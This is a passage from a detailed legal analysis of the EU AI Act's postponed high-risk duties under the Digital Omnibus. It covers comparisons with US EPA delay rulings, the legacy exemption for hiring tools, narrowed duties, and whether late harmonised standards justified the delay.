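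EPA and the industry groups also argued that the delay merely preserved the status quo, because most of the major duties would start later anyway. The court rejected that baseline and measured the delay against the rule's requirements. The equivalent baseline for the AI Act is the enacted timetable.

The judges also noticed a contradiction between EPA's claims that the delay would spare companies a substantial burden and that the public would lose very little. If companies would otherwise have been working to comply, the delay stopped that work. Anyone who argues that the AI Act delay saves companies a great deal and does not harm job applicants faces the same difficulty. One way to resolve it is to show that the early spending would have been wasted, for instance because companies would have had to redo the work once the standards arrived.

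The court also accepted that a delay can harm people before any accident happens. The United Steelworkers union had about 25,000 members in 350 of the plants. The union's side had the right to sue because these members were living and working with a higher risk than they would have faced under the rule.

#### How the AI Act delay compares

The AI Act delay would do better under these rulings than EPA's delays did. Parliament and the Council replaced the old dates with new ones through the same procedure they had used to adopt the Act, which is broadly what the courts wanted from EPA. Their reason, the lack of standards, concerns companies' ability to comply, whereas in 2017 EPA mostly cited its own wish to reconsider. The D.C. Circuit called its 2018 ruling narrow and said EPA could still change the rule's substance and dates, subject to review of the agency's reasons.

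The American cases therefore support one of the critics' points, that a delay changes the rule, but they don't show that this particular change was wrong. They do leave Parliament and the Council to explain the delay's length and breadth. For instance, an employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell workers that it is about to use a high-risk system on them, but the delay covers that duty too.

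### Non-regression in EU and environmental law

EU law has its own narrow rule against backward steps. In *Repubblika* (case C-896/19, decided in 2021), a Maltese association that promotes the rule of law challenged the prime minister's role in appointing judges. The Court of Justice of the EU held that a member state may not change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law, a value every state commits to on joining the Union. But it found Malta's system compatible with EU law. A 2016 reform had created a committee to assess candidates, which strengthened judicial independence compared with when Malta joined.

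The case concerned the independence of judges, and its rule would be difficult to extend to the timetable of a product safety law. The Court's method is more useful here. The Court compared the level of protection before and after Malta changed its constitution, and did not hold the change alone against Malta.

Environmental lawyers have argued for a broader principle of non-regression, under which protection may rise but not fall. France wrote such a principle into its Environment Code in 2016. That year, the French Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, read it as limiting the authorities that write regulations but leaving parliament free to change the law. The American courts made a similar distinction when they stressed that EPA had only the powers Congress gave it.

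The EU accepted a limited form of non-regression in its 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom. Neither side may lower its environmental or labour protection below the level in place at the end of 2020 if doing so affects trade or investment between them. The AI Act did not exist in 2020, so that level does not include its duties for high-risk AI systems.

### Why none of these tests binds the EU legislature

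No test described here binds Parliament and the Council when they change a date in the AI Act. The Covenant binds states, and the EU has not joined it. The Administrative Procedure Act applies to American agencies, and the rule in *Repubblika* applies to member states. EU law has no general rule that forbids the EU's own legislature from lowering a level of protection.

One reason is that a legislature has wider discretion than an agency. EPA lost in 2017 and 2018 largely because it went beyond the powers Congress had given it. Parliament and the Council make the law themselves, within limits set by the EU treaties. The Court of Justice can annul an EU law that breaches fundamental rights or is disproportionate. But where lawmakers have weighed political, economic and social interests, the Court normally intervenes only if their choice is manifestly inappropriate. Under that standard, it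 would probably uphold a delay with fixed dates and stated reasons.

The EU Court of Justice might not accept a delay with no end date. In *Test-Achats* (case C-236/09, decided in 2011), it struck down an exemption in an EU equality law that let insurers keep charging men and women different premiums indefinitely. The Court accepted that lawmakers may phase in equal treatment, but not that they may set themselves a goal and then allow an exception to it with no time limit.

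The other reason is that the AI Act is mainly product law. Article 14 governs how providers build a system, and it gives a job applicant no individual entitlement comparable to unemployment benefit. The Covenant contains no right to human oversight of AI. The link is closest where a high-risk system helps to decide something the Covenant does cover, such as a claim for benefits. All 27 member states are parties to the Covenant, and the Committee said in a 2016 statement that governments cannot ignore their human rights duties when they take decisions as members of an international organisation. Ministers voting in the Council should arguably have applied the Committee's questions to the delay, at least for such systems. This argument would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, since the statement is about loans and austerity.

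### Questions for the AI Act delay

The tests can still supply criteria for a political judgement. Courts and experts in different legal systems, and on different subjects, repeatedly asked how long a measure lasts, whether its stated reasons are sound, and what protection people had before it. Warwick's criticism is a reason to also ask who took part in the decision and who checked it. If a delay only had to be temporary and necessary, the institutions that wanted it could largely decide for themselves that it met the test.

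None of the tests covers how quickly the need for protection might change during a delay. They were about benefits, factories and judges, where that need changes fairly slowly. Postponing a chemical safety rule by 20 months means losing roughly 20 months of protection. If AI systems change a great deal during a 16-month delay, the loss could be much larger than if a chemical rule were delayed for the same time.

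The table sets each test beside the question it suggests for the AI Act delay.

| Test | What a government or agency must show | Question for the AI Act delay |
|---|---|---|
| UN Committee, 2012: temporary | The measure covers only the period of crisis | Does the delay end, and does its length match the shortage of standards? |
| UN Committee, 2012: necessary and proportionate | Any other policy, or none, would harm rights more | Were standards and authorities really unready, and would a narrower delay have been enough? |
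| UN Committee, 2012: non-discriminatory | Disadvantaged people do not bear a disproportionate share of the harm | Who goes without protection in the meantime? |
| UN Committee, 2012: minimum core | Essential protection stays in place throughout | Which duties kept their dates and their wording? |
| General Comment 19, 2007 | It examined alternatives, involved affected groups and had an independent review | Who asked for the delay, who had a say in it, and who checked the case for it? |
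| Third Circuit, 1982 | It changed the date by the procedure for changing the rule | Did only the dates change, or does the delay remove duties for some systems altogether? |
| D.C. Circuit, 2017 | It had legal power to suspend the rule, even briefly | None in dispute, since Parliament and the Council had the power |
| D.C. Circuit, 2018 | It had good reasons for the delay's length and breadth, measured against the original rule | Why 16 and 12 months, why all the duties, and what do people lose compared with the enacted timetable? |
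| *Repubblika* and environmental non-regression | Protection is no lower after the change than before | Will oversight under the new dates be at least as strong as the Act originally promised? |
| No existing test | | Does waiting cost more because AI is advancing quickly? |

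## Did the duties change, or only the dates?

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed duties as well as dates, though it left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. It rewrote rules on safety components, staff training, registration and fines, moved AI in machinery to another law, and added new bans. But the later dates could reduce oversight the most, because a system that reaches the market before the application date may never have to meet the high-risk requirements. Each month of postponement increases the number of systems that may be exempt.

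### How a later date can become a permanent exemption

The legacy exemption in Article 111(2) covers systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, until their design changes significantly. In the 2024 text, the cut-off was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced it with the date the high-risk rules start to apply, which is now 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring.

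Parliament and the Council could have delayed the high-risk duties without moving the cut-off date before which a system must launch to be exempt. The law firm Slaughter and May's commentary *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, written before the Omnibus became law, assumed that they would. Companies launching a system between August 2026 and December 2027 would then have had extra time to comply but no exemption, which the firm thought made the delay less useful to business. The Omnibus would have changed little more than the dates of the high-risk duties. By moving the cut-off too, Parliament and the Council gave these companies an exemption that, for systems sold to private buyers, has no end date.

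Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, later units of the same type and model are also exempt and need no additional certification. Recitals are introductory text that helps to interpret the articles.

Suppose a company first sells a CV-ranking system to private employers on 1 September 2026. Under the old timetable, the cut-off and the start of the high-risk duties would both have fallen a month earlier, so the company would have had to comply from its first sale. Under the new timetable, it can sell the system without the override that Article 14 requires and still be selling identical copies in 2029.

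An employer that buys a copy in 2029 is exempt as well, because Article 111(2) covers "operators", a term that includes deployers. The employer would not have to assign a competent person to oversee the system or tell applicants that it was using the system. If a competing provider launches a similar system on 3 December 2027, both that provider and its customers must meet every duty from the start. The Act's bans apply in both cases.

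The new cut-off also helps companies whose systems were already exempt, because only changes made after the cut-off can end the exemption. If a provider redesigns its 2025 hiring tool in March 2027, the tool stays exempt, whereas the old timetable would have brought it under the high-risk rules.

The exemption does end for systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, a date that the Omnibus did not move. But because of the 16-month postponement, a system for ministries that first goes on sale on 1 September 2026 no longer has to comply at once. Its protections can be delayed until the 2030 deadline, three years and eleven months later.

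| Hiring system | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| On sale to private employers since 2025, redesigned in March 2027 | Must comply after the redesign | Exempt until a significant design change on or after 2 December 2027 |
| First sold to private employers on 1 September 2026 | Must comply from the first sale | Exempt until a significant design change on or after 2 December 2027 |
| First sold to public authorities on 1 September 2026 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
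| First sold to private employers on 3 December 2027 | Must comply from the first sale | Must comply from the first sale |

For AI in regulated products, the cut-off seems to have moved by 24 months and the duties by only 12. The old cut-off was 2 August 2026, a year before the duties for these systems were due to start. On the natural reading of the new text, the cut-off is now 2 August 2028, the day the duties start. A provider that launches an AI safety component for lifts in January 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027, but is now exempt.

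Parliament and the Council justify the exemption by the need to give providers enough time and to clarify which systems it covers. This argument is fair, since a company that launches a system in 2027 cannot build it to standards that do not exist yet, and it may be harsh to make that company redesign the system a few months later. But the argument only supports a longer transition, and the exemption for private buyers has no end date. Lawmakers set a 2030 deadline for public authorities, so they could have set one for private buyers too.

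### The race to market

Some people who followed the negotiations expect companies to exploit the new cut-off. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warning that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, saw a particular incentive to launch high-risk systems early, because they carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, said that some companies might rush out risky systems to avoid compliance costs.

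Providers have an incentive to sell before the cut-off, because they need only one lawful sale before that date to exempt every identical copy they sell later. A company with a finished product in November 2027 would have an obvious reason not to wait until January to start selling it.

It is less certain that companies will rush to launch before the deadline. Caroli, Lagodinsky and Vranken spoke in April 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and Soares gives no example of a company that had brought a launch forward. The old timetable already rewarded launching before August 2026, and the Omnibus extended that incentive by 16 months. A company that rushes must then leave the system's design largely unchanged, and may lose customers who want a system that meets the Act's requirements. A large bank, for example, may insist on one to protect itself. But these drawbacks would deter cautious companies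 more than careless ones, which are the bigger worry for job applicants.

### Do frequent updates end the exemption?

Defenders of the exemption can reply that few AI products will stay exempt for long because they change so often. That depends on what counts as a "significant change", which the Omnibus does not define.

Lawmakers explained in recital 177 of the original Act that a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act does define. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's commentary, reads the new text the same way. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a think tank's series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, sets out the definition. A modification is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

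1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

CERRE tries this out on a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Together, those changes are likely to be substantial. CERRE finds more ordinary changes harder to classify:

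- The retailer starts using the system for all the jobs it advertises.
- It retrains the system on the past twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift how well the system performs for different demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist threshold through the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

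The answer for the new model depends partly on whether the provider anticipated such an update in the initial assessment. A provider can therefore cover many later changes by describing them broadly in that assessment.

A hiring tool launched in September 2026 may have no initial assessment, because the Act does not yet require one. A strict authority could conclude that the provider foresaw no changes, so any change that affects compliance would end the exemption. The provider could answer that a change cannot affect the compliance of a system that never had to comply. CERRE notes a similar difficulty with general-purpose AI systems, which also lack an assessed starting point. Neither the Act nor the Omnibus resolves this difficulty for exempt systems.

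Recital 39 also contains a smaller inconsistency about when later units are exempt. Under one sentence, they are exempt only while the design "remains unchanged", so even a minor alteration would end the exemption. Under another, the duties apply only after a significant change. The second version matches Article 111(2), and an article prevails over a recital.

Guidance on other EU laws suggests how the Commission might draw the line. Its general guide to product rules allows companies to treat software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Under its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, the question is whether an update brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The closest parallel is the guidance on older medical devices that can stay on the market under their previous certificates,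 which includes a flowchart and examples of software changes that do and do not count as significant.

The AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are a consultation draft and deal mainly with which systems are high-risk, rather than with substantial modification.

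The reply about updates is therefore partly right. A tool that gains new functions or new uses will probably lose its exemption, and a vendor that keeps replacing the underlying model risks losing it too. But a scoring tool that needs only routine retraining could stay exempt for years. Authorities may struggle to notice when a design has changed, because providers of exempt tools don't have to keep technical documentation or logs.

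The exemption may discourage improvements. For example, installing a newer model that rejects fewer qualified women could bring a hiring tool under the high-risk rules, so a provider that wanted to avoid those rules would have a reason to keep the worse model.

Nobody can yet say how many systems will stay exempt, because that depends on guidelines the Commission has not finished and design decisions companies have not made.

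### Duties that became narrower or softer

Critics have faulted the other amendments both for weakening the Act and for changing too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". Her criticism is some evidence against the view that Parliament and the Council stripped the Act of its substance, but changes too small to satisfy the Act's opponents can still matter to the people the Act protects.

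#### Safety components

AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The old definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but left "safety function" undefined. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property. Parliament and the Council add that the provider determines that purpose.

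AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that predicts demand for a lift to shorten waiting times would normally fall outside the definition, but it would be covered if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open.

This is arguably a weakening, because more now depends on how a provider describes its own product. A product's AI also no longer counts as high-risk under this route if the product needs a third-party assessment only because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

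However, the test of what happens when a component fails does not depend on the provider's description. In March 2026, the European Parliament had proposed a narrower approach, under which AI would have had a safety function only if the product or system needed it to comply with EU safety requirements. The Commission's draft guidelines may also cover more AI in regulated products than businesses had assumed, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Another law firm, Arthur Cox, notes that only the AI Act's definition matters for this purpose, so a company could not rely on a narrower one in a product law.

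The new definition excludes some borderline products but still covers those whose AI could hurt someone if it failed, so it is closer to a clarification than a weakening.

#### AI literacy

Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Commission proposed ending this duty for companies, with the Commission and member states encouraging training instead. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but lowered the standard. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

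Critics can point out that inspectors no longer have a "sufficient level" to judge a company's training against. The timing makes this worse, because deployers don't have to assign oversight of hiring tools to competent people until December 2027. Until then, Article 4 is the Act's main rule on whether recruiters understand those tools.

The change softens the duty only modestly, because the old duty already demanded no more than best efforts. Parliament and the Council argue that strict obligations did not suit every company and were a particular burden on small ones. The new text also obliges the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to recommend common objectives. These could help companies that want to train their staff, but they give inspectors little basis for acting against companies that do not.

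#### Registration

The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they classify as not high-risk, for instance because the systems only do preparatory work. It considered this registration a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request.

Parliament objected that registration was crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and the final law keeps it. But the Omnibus no longer requires providers to summarise on the registration form why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or to list the member states where it is available.

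An applicant or a trade union can therefore find out that a hiring tool exists and which exception its provider relies on, but not the provider's reasons. This slightly weakens public scrutiny. Authorities lose less, because they can request the full assessment and, as CERRE explains, correct a wrong classification. The rejected proposal would have done more damage, because authorities cannot easily request the assessment of a system they don't know exists.

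#### Smaller companies

The original Act had lighter procedures for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extends several of them to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These mid-caps can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The Omnibus also opens a simplified version of the quality management system, previously for microenterprises, to all small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises.

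Small mid-caps also face lower maximum fines. The ordinary maximum for breaching high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small mid-caps it is now the lower of the two. The maximum for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million has therefore fallen from €15 million to €4.5 million. This change does not apply to fines for breaking the Act's bans.

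The objection is that the harm a hiring tool can do depends little on the size of the company that made it. A provider with 700 employees may sort millions of applications. But the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, are the same for companies of every size, and the Omnibus requires a proportionate quality management system to keep the same rigour. Simpler paperwork may also lead more small companies to comply. The applicant keeps the same legal safeguards, but the company faces weaker consequences for ignoring them.

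#### Changes that are harder to classify

Some other amendments make one form of oversight easier and another harder, or depend heavily on how authorities use them.

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Case for calling it a weakening | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias | The Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases | Deployers, and providers of other AI systems and models, may also do it where strictly necessary | More companies can process data that privacy law specially protects | Companies can find discrimination they could not otherwise measure, and the Commission's looser test of "necessary" failed |
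| Testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox | Open to Annex III systems | Also open to AI in regulated products, in some sectors only if a member state allows it | More people may encounter a product before anyone has assessed it | Tests need a plan and safeguards, and may reveal faults before the product goes on sale |
| Access to documents for equality bodies and other rights authorities | They could request documentation kept under the Act | They must send requests to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the company if necessary | Requests may stall at an authority that is short of staff | The authority must act without undue delay, and rights bodies keep their direct powers under other laws |
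| Plans for monitoring a system after sale | The Commission was to adopt a binding template | The Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 | Plans may be harder for authorities to compare | Providers must still monitor their systems, and can fit the plan to the product |

The change on sensitive data could help human oversight most. A company that suspects that its hiring tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group may need data on ethnicity to confirm it. But the Omnibus permits such checks without requiring them, so companies can leave their tools unchecked.

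### Duties that moved to other laws

The Omnibus takes AI in machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a web commentary, concludes that this relocates the protection rather than dropping it.

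That fairly describes the law, but the new requirements do not exist yet. The Commission must adopt them in a delegated act, a type of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block. If the Commission is late or either institution objects, AI in machinery could still have no equivalent rules in August 2028.

The requirements the Commission must carry over include Article 14 but not Article 26, which obliges deployers to assign competent people to oversight. A manufacturer would have to build a machine so that someone could stop it, but AI law would not impose the matching duty on the factory owner. Workplace safety law may fill part of that gap, since it already requires employers to train workers who use machines.

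Defenders can reasonably argue that the move lets a manufacturer follow one regulation instead of two, and rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery standards are ready. Michael McNamara, who led the negotiations for Parliament, acknowledged in his interview with Soares that overlapping rules can be difficult for companies. But he warned that moving AI rules into sectoral laws could delay standards and end up reducing regulation. Nobody can tell whether the move weakens oversight until the Commission has written the requirements.

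Negotiators had also argued about other products, including medical devices and toys. Caroli warned that if a chatbot in a doll told a child to do something harmful, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until toy safety law contained rules on AI. The final law moved only machinery, so AI in toys and medical devices can still fall under the high-risk requirements.

For those products, however, the Omnibus gave the Commission a new power, in Article 2(13), to limit specific duties where a product law provides equivalent or higher protection. The original Act let manufacturers combine paperwork and procedures under the two sets of rules, but they still had to meet all the requirements. The Commission must specify the limits by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can again object.

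The Commission can limit duties including the human oversight requirements in Article 14. For instance, if medical device law already required that surgeons be able to stop a robot safely, the Commission could free the manufacturer from proving this again under the AI Act. It cannot do this for hiring tools or other systems that are high-risk only because of their use.

Parliament and the Council set two conditions. The product law must provide equivalent protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights", and the limit must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The word "or" may be a weakness because product laws tend to deal with physical safety. A medical device can be safe to use but work less well for some ethnic groups, so patients could lose a protection against discrimination if the Commission treated equivalent safety as sufficient. The second condition should prevent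 this, but the Commission would be the first to judge whether its own act reduces protection.

By contrast, the Omnibus expanded the Commission's duty under aviation law, requiring it to take the high-risk requirements into account in more of its civil aviation rules.

### Duties that became stronger

The clearest additions are the bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell a system intended to generate such material. They also may not sell one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it without significant technical modification, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to generate it.

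These bans do not weaken the Act, and their critics mainly question how much the bans will achieve. Soares reports that Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe criticised earlier drafts for not making clear which safeguards would be enough. They also worried that checking for consent could itself create privacy risks. The final text gives more detail, with examples such as training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output, but a court will still have to decide what is "adequate" in a particular case.

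The start date was a compromise. McNamara had hoped the ban on intimate imagery could apply as early as July 2026, while the Council had wanted a date around February 2027.

The Omnibus also strengthened a less noticed duty in Article 25. If a company turns a general-purpose AI system into a hiring tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it may not know how the original system fails. The original provider already had to cooperate with that company, and the Omnibus now specifies that this includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A provider that refuses can be fined.

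A provider can still avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Where the duty applies, it could make human oversight more effective, because a recruiter is more likely to catch a hiring tool's mistakes if the tool's maker knows which mistakes it tends to make. But Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so the stronger duty will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

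## Was the delay needed because standards and authorities were not ready?

On 2 August 2026, the day the duties for hiring tools were due to start, providers had no harmonised standard to follow on human oversight or any other high-risk requirement. The official reason for the delay was therefore largely true. It is harder to say whether it justified the delay, because companies could have met some of the postponed duties without a standard.

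### The official reason

In recital 40 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite the late standards, guidance and national authorities, as well as the lack of "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. They conclude that these delays threatened the effective start of the high-risk duties and could have raised costs so much that keeping the original date was not justified.

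Most of this wording comes from the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal for the law. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission adds that governments were late to designate the bodies that carry out independent conformity assessments. It estimates that the whole proposal could save €297 million to €433 million, but doesn't give a separate figure for the delay or say how many countries lacked an authority.

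### What was ready, and when

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, to write the standards by April 2025. Meeting that deadline would have given providers 15 months to apply them before August 2026.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes seven main standards. One covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the others cover quality management, risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness. By early 2026, only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, when outsiders can read and comment on a draft. The other six were still confidential working drafts. CEN and CENELEC hoped to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and planned to save time by publishing six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote.

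The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference to a first harmonised standard, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers following this standard are presumed to conform with Article 17, on quality management. The reference appeared 11 weeks after the old application date and more than 13 months before the new one.

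The first standard does not cover Article 14, and the one that does may come much later. The quality management draft took about nine months from the end of its public enquiry to reach the Official Journal. If the human oversight draft finished its enquiry in December 2026 and then took as long, its reference would appear around September 2027, less than three months before the duty starts. The shortened procedure may speed this up, but the 16-month delay still does not look excessive for the human oversight standard.

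The Commission also missed its deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Article 6(5) of the Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. In its November 2025 proposal, it had listed twelve kinds of guidance still in preparation, including guidelines on the high-risk requirements.

Late guidance did not delay every duty, however. The Commission adopted its final guidelines on the Article 50 transparency rules on 20 July 2026, 13 days before those rules applied, but Parliament and the Council still kept the date for new systems. This may be because telling people they are talking to a machine is simpler than building an effective override.

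The evidence on national authorities is thinner, since Rost's count of 14 member states without an authority dates from August 2025. A later count would answer only part of the question, because recruiting staff who can inspect a hiring tool takes a government much longer than naming an authority.

The shortage of conformity assessment bodies affected fewer systems than the official reason suggests. Parliament and the Council note in recital 43 that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve these bodies. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, does its own assessment. For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus eases the shortage by letting bodies already approved under product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months, under certain conditions.

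### The Commission's proposal to start when support was ready

The Commission did not originally propose fixed dates. It wanted a readiness condition, meaning that the duties would start only once support for companies was available, with a backstop date in case that took too long. The mechanism had four steps:

1. The Commission would assess whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could include harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines.
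2. If they were, it would adopt a decision confirming this.
3. The duties would start 6 months after the decision for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products.
4. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that support was available, the duties for hiring tools would have started on 1 August 2027 and those for AI in lifts on 1 February 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the start date for hiring tools, because the backstop date would have come first.

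Parliament and the Council kept the Commission's two backstop dates and dropped the rest of its mechanism. Under the final law, the duties therefore start on the latest dates the Commission had proposed, even if every standard is ready a year earlier.

The mechanism also had serious faults. The Commission did not specify which measures had to be available, so it could have found its own guidelines sufficient or waited for all seven standards. It would have been judging its own work, since it writes the guidelines and decides whether to publish references to standards. The condition also covered only support for compliance, even though late national authorities were part of the reason for the delay, so the duties could have started in a country that had nobody to enforce them.

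Companies would have had to plan without knowing when the rules would apply. In January 2027, the provider of a hiring tool would not have known whether it had until the summer or until December to build an override. Six months' notice might also have been too short to redesign a system, test it and write the documentation.

### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

The recitals do not directly explain why Parliament and the Council rejected the mechanism. The closest is recital 40, which calls on the Commission to have support in place "in due time" to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. Fixed dates serve both aims, because companies can plan for them and a late standard no longer moves them automatically. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses, advises against planning on a further extension.

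But fixed dates do not fit well with the official reason. The law obliges companies to comply from December 2027 whether or not the standards exist, and it should not do that if companies cannot comply without them. If they can, it is less clear why they could not have started in August 2026.

Defenders of the delay can answer that standards are helpful but not indispensable. A provider can comply without them, but at a higher cost and with less confidence that an authority will agree. On this view, the delay gives CEN and CENELEC a reasonable chance to finish, after which companies must comply using whatever standards exist. This position is coherent but more modest than the claim that the duties could not start without standards. It requires weighing the extra cost to companies against what job applicants lose during the delay.

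### Could companies have complied without standards?

The Act never made its requirements depend on standards. Nannini and colleagues point out that the requirements are fixed in the law, while the draft standards can still change. They work out what any standard would have to address from the wording of the requirements, and use this to draw up a twelve-step compliance process for companies that build AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with little human involvement). The basic task they identify is a full inventory of the agent's actions, the data it uses, the other systems it connects to and the people it affects. A company that sells an agent to screen CVs and send rejection emails could make that inventory without a standard.

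The same is true of much of Article 14. A provider doesn't need a standard to know that a recruiter should be able to invite a candidate whom the tool ranked last. A standard would help most with the harder questions of when the recruiter understands the tool "properly" and how far the screen's design must go to counter automation bias.

Article 41 of the Act also gave the Commission a way to fill the gap. The Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards organisations miss their deadline and no reference to a harmonised standard is likely to be published within a reasonable time. Providers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard gives. The April 2025 deadline passed more than a year before the duties were due to start, so the Commission had grounds to consider this route. However, writing the specifications would have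 required the same scarce expertise, and the Commission was already behind with its own guidelines. If it had rushed them, providers might have built their systems to a poor specification and then rebuilt them when the standards arrived.

The lack of national authorities is a weaker excuse for companies, because a legal duty binds a company even when no inspector is available. In addition, the Omnibus makes the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both. A company that sells a hiring tool built on its own large language model is therefore supervised even if a government has failed to appoint an authority.

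These points show that compliance was possible in August 2026, at least for a company with good lawyers and engineers. A firm with ten employees would have found it much harder to work out how much testing the general wording required.

### Could starting on time have weakened oversight?

Companies' costs are one argument for waiting. Another is that duties that start before anyone knows how to apply them might produce worse human oversight, for several reasons.

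Authorities could interpret the same words differently. One might accept a hiring tool that shows the recruiter a score and a button to reject it, while another might require the tool to explain the score. A provider selling across the EU could design for the more lenient authority and argue that its product had already passed. Parliament and the Council mention the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application" in recital 40.

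Weak early designs could also last. Once thousands of employers have bought a tool with a poor override, its maker will resist a standard that requires a better override. The people who write the standard may then treat the existing design as normal practice.

Uncertainty could lead companies to avoid the duties altogether. A provider that cannot tell what Article 14 requires has a stronger reason to claim that its tool only does preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk. Others might produce extensive documentation in case an inspector asks, without changing what the recruiter sees on screen.

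Finally, companies may stop taking a duty seriously if nobody enforces it. A provider that ignores Article 14 for a year without consequences may assume it can keep ignoring it.

All of this is plausible, but Parliament and the Council offer no evidence in the recitals of how large these effects would have been. The argument would also justify delaying most broad legal duties, which are unclear until authorities and courts work out their meaning from real cases. The people writing a standard on human oversight might learn a good deal, including which designs fail, from a year of recruiters trying to overrule hiring tools under a binding law.

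Waiting also causes similar problems. Providers can sell tools with poor overrides during the delay, and the legacy exemption lets many of those designs stay on the market. Companies can also conclude that they need not prepare on time when a duty is postponed, just as they can when it is not enforced. The case for delay is therefore strongest for requirements where the standard will supply most of the content, such as accuracy testing, and weak for duties that an employer can understand by reading them.

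### Who gains when support is late?

A readiness condition can reward delay by the people responsible for getting ready. Companies that must follow a standard can send experts to help write it, and some may prefer it to arrive late if the law waits for it. They might be able to delay it just by asking for another round of comments. Governments save money while they put off staffing an authority, and the Commission faces less pressure to finish its guidelines if it can postpone the duties that depend on them.

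Lateness alone is poor evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. The subject is new, the standards have to cover uses as different as exam scoring and surgical robots, and CEN and CENELEC shortened their own procedure to catch up. But when the working drafts are confidential, a trade union or a small company without a seat on the committee cannot easily tell a hard technical problem from deliberate delay.

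In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards organisations develop AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More open drafting would make delay easier to notice, though it would not remove the incentive to delay.

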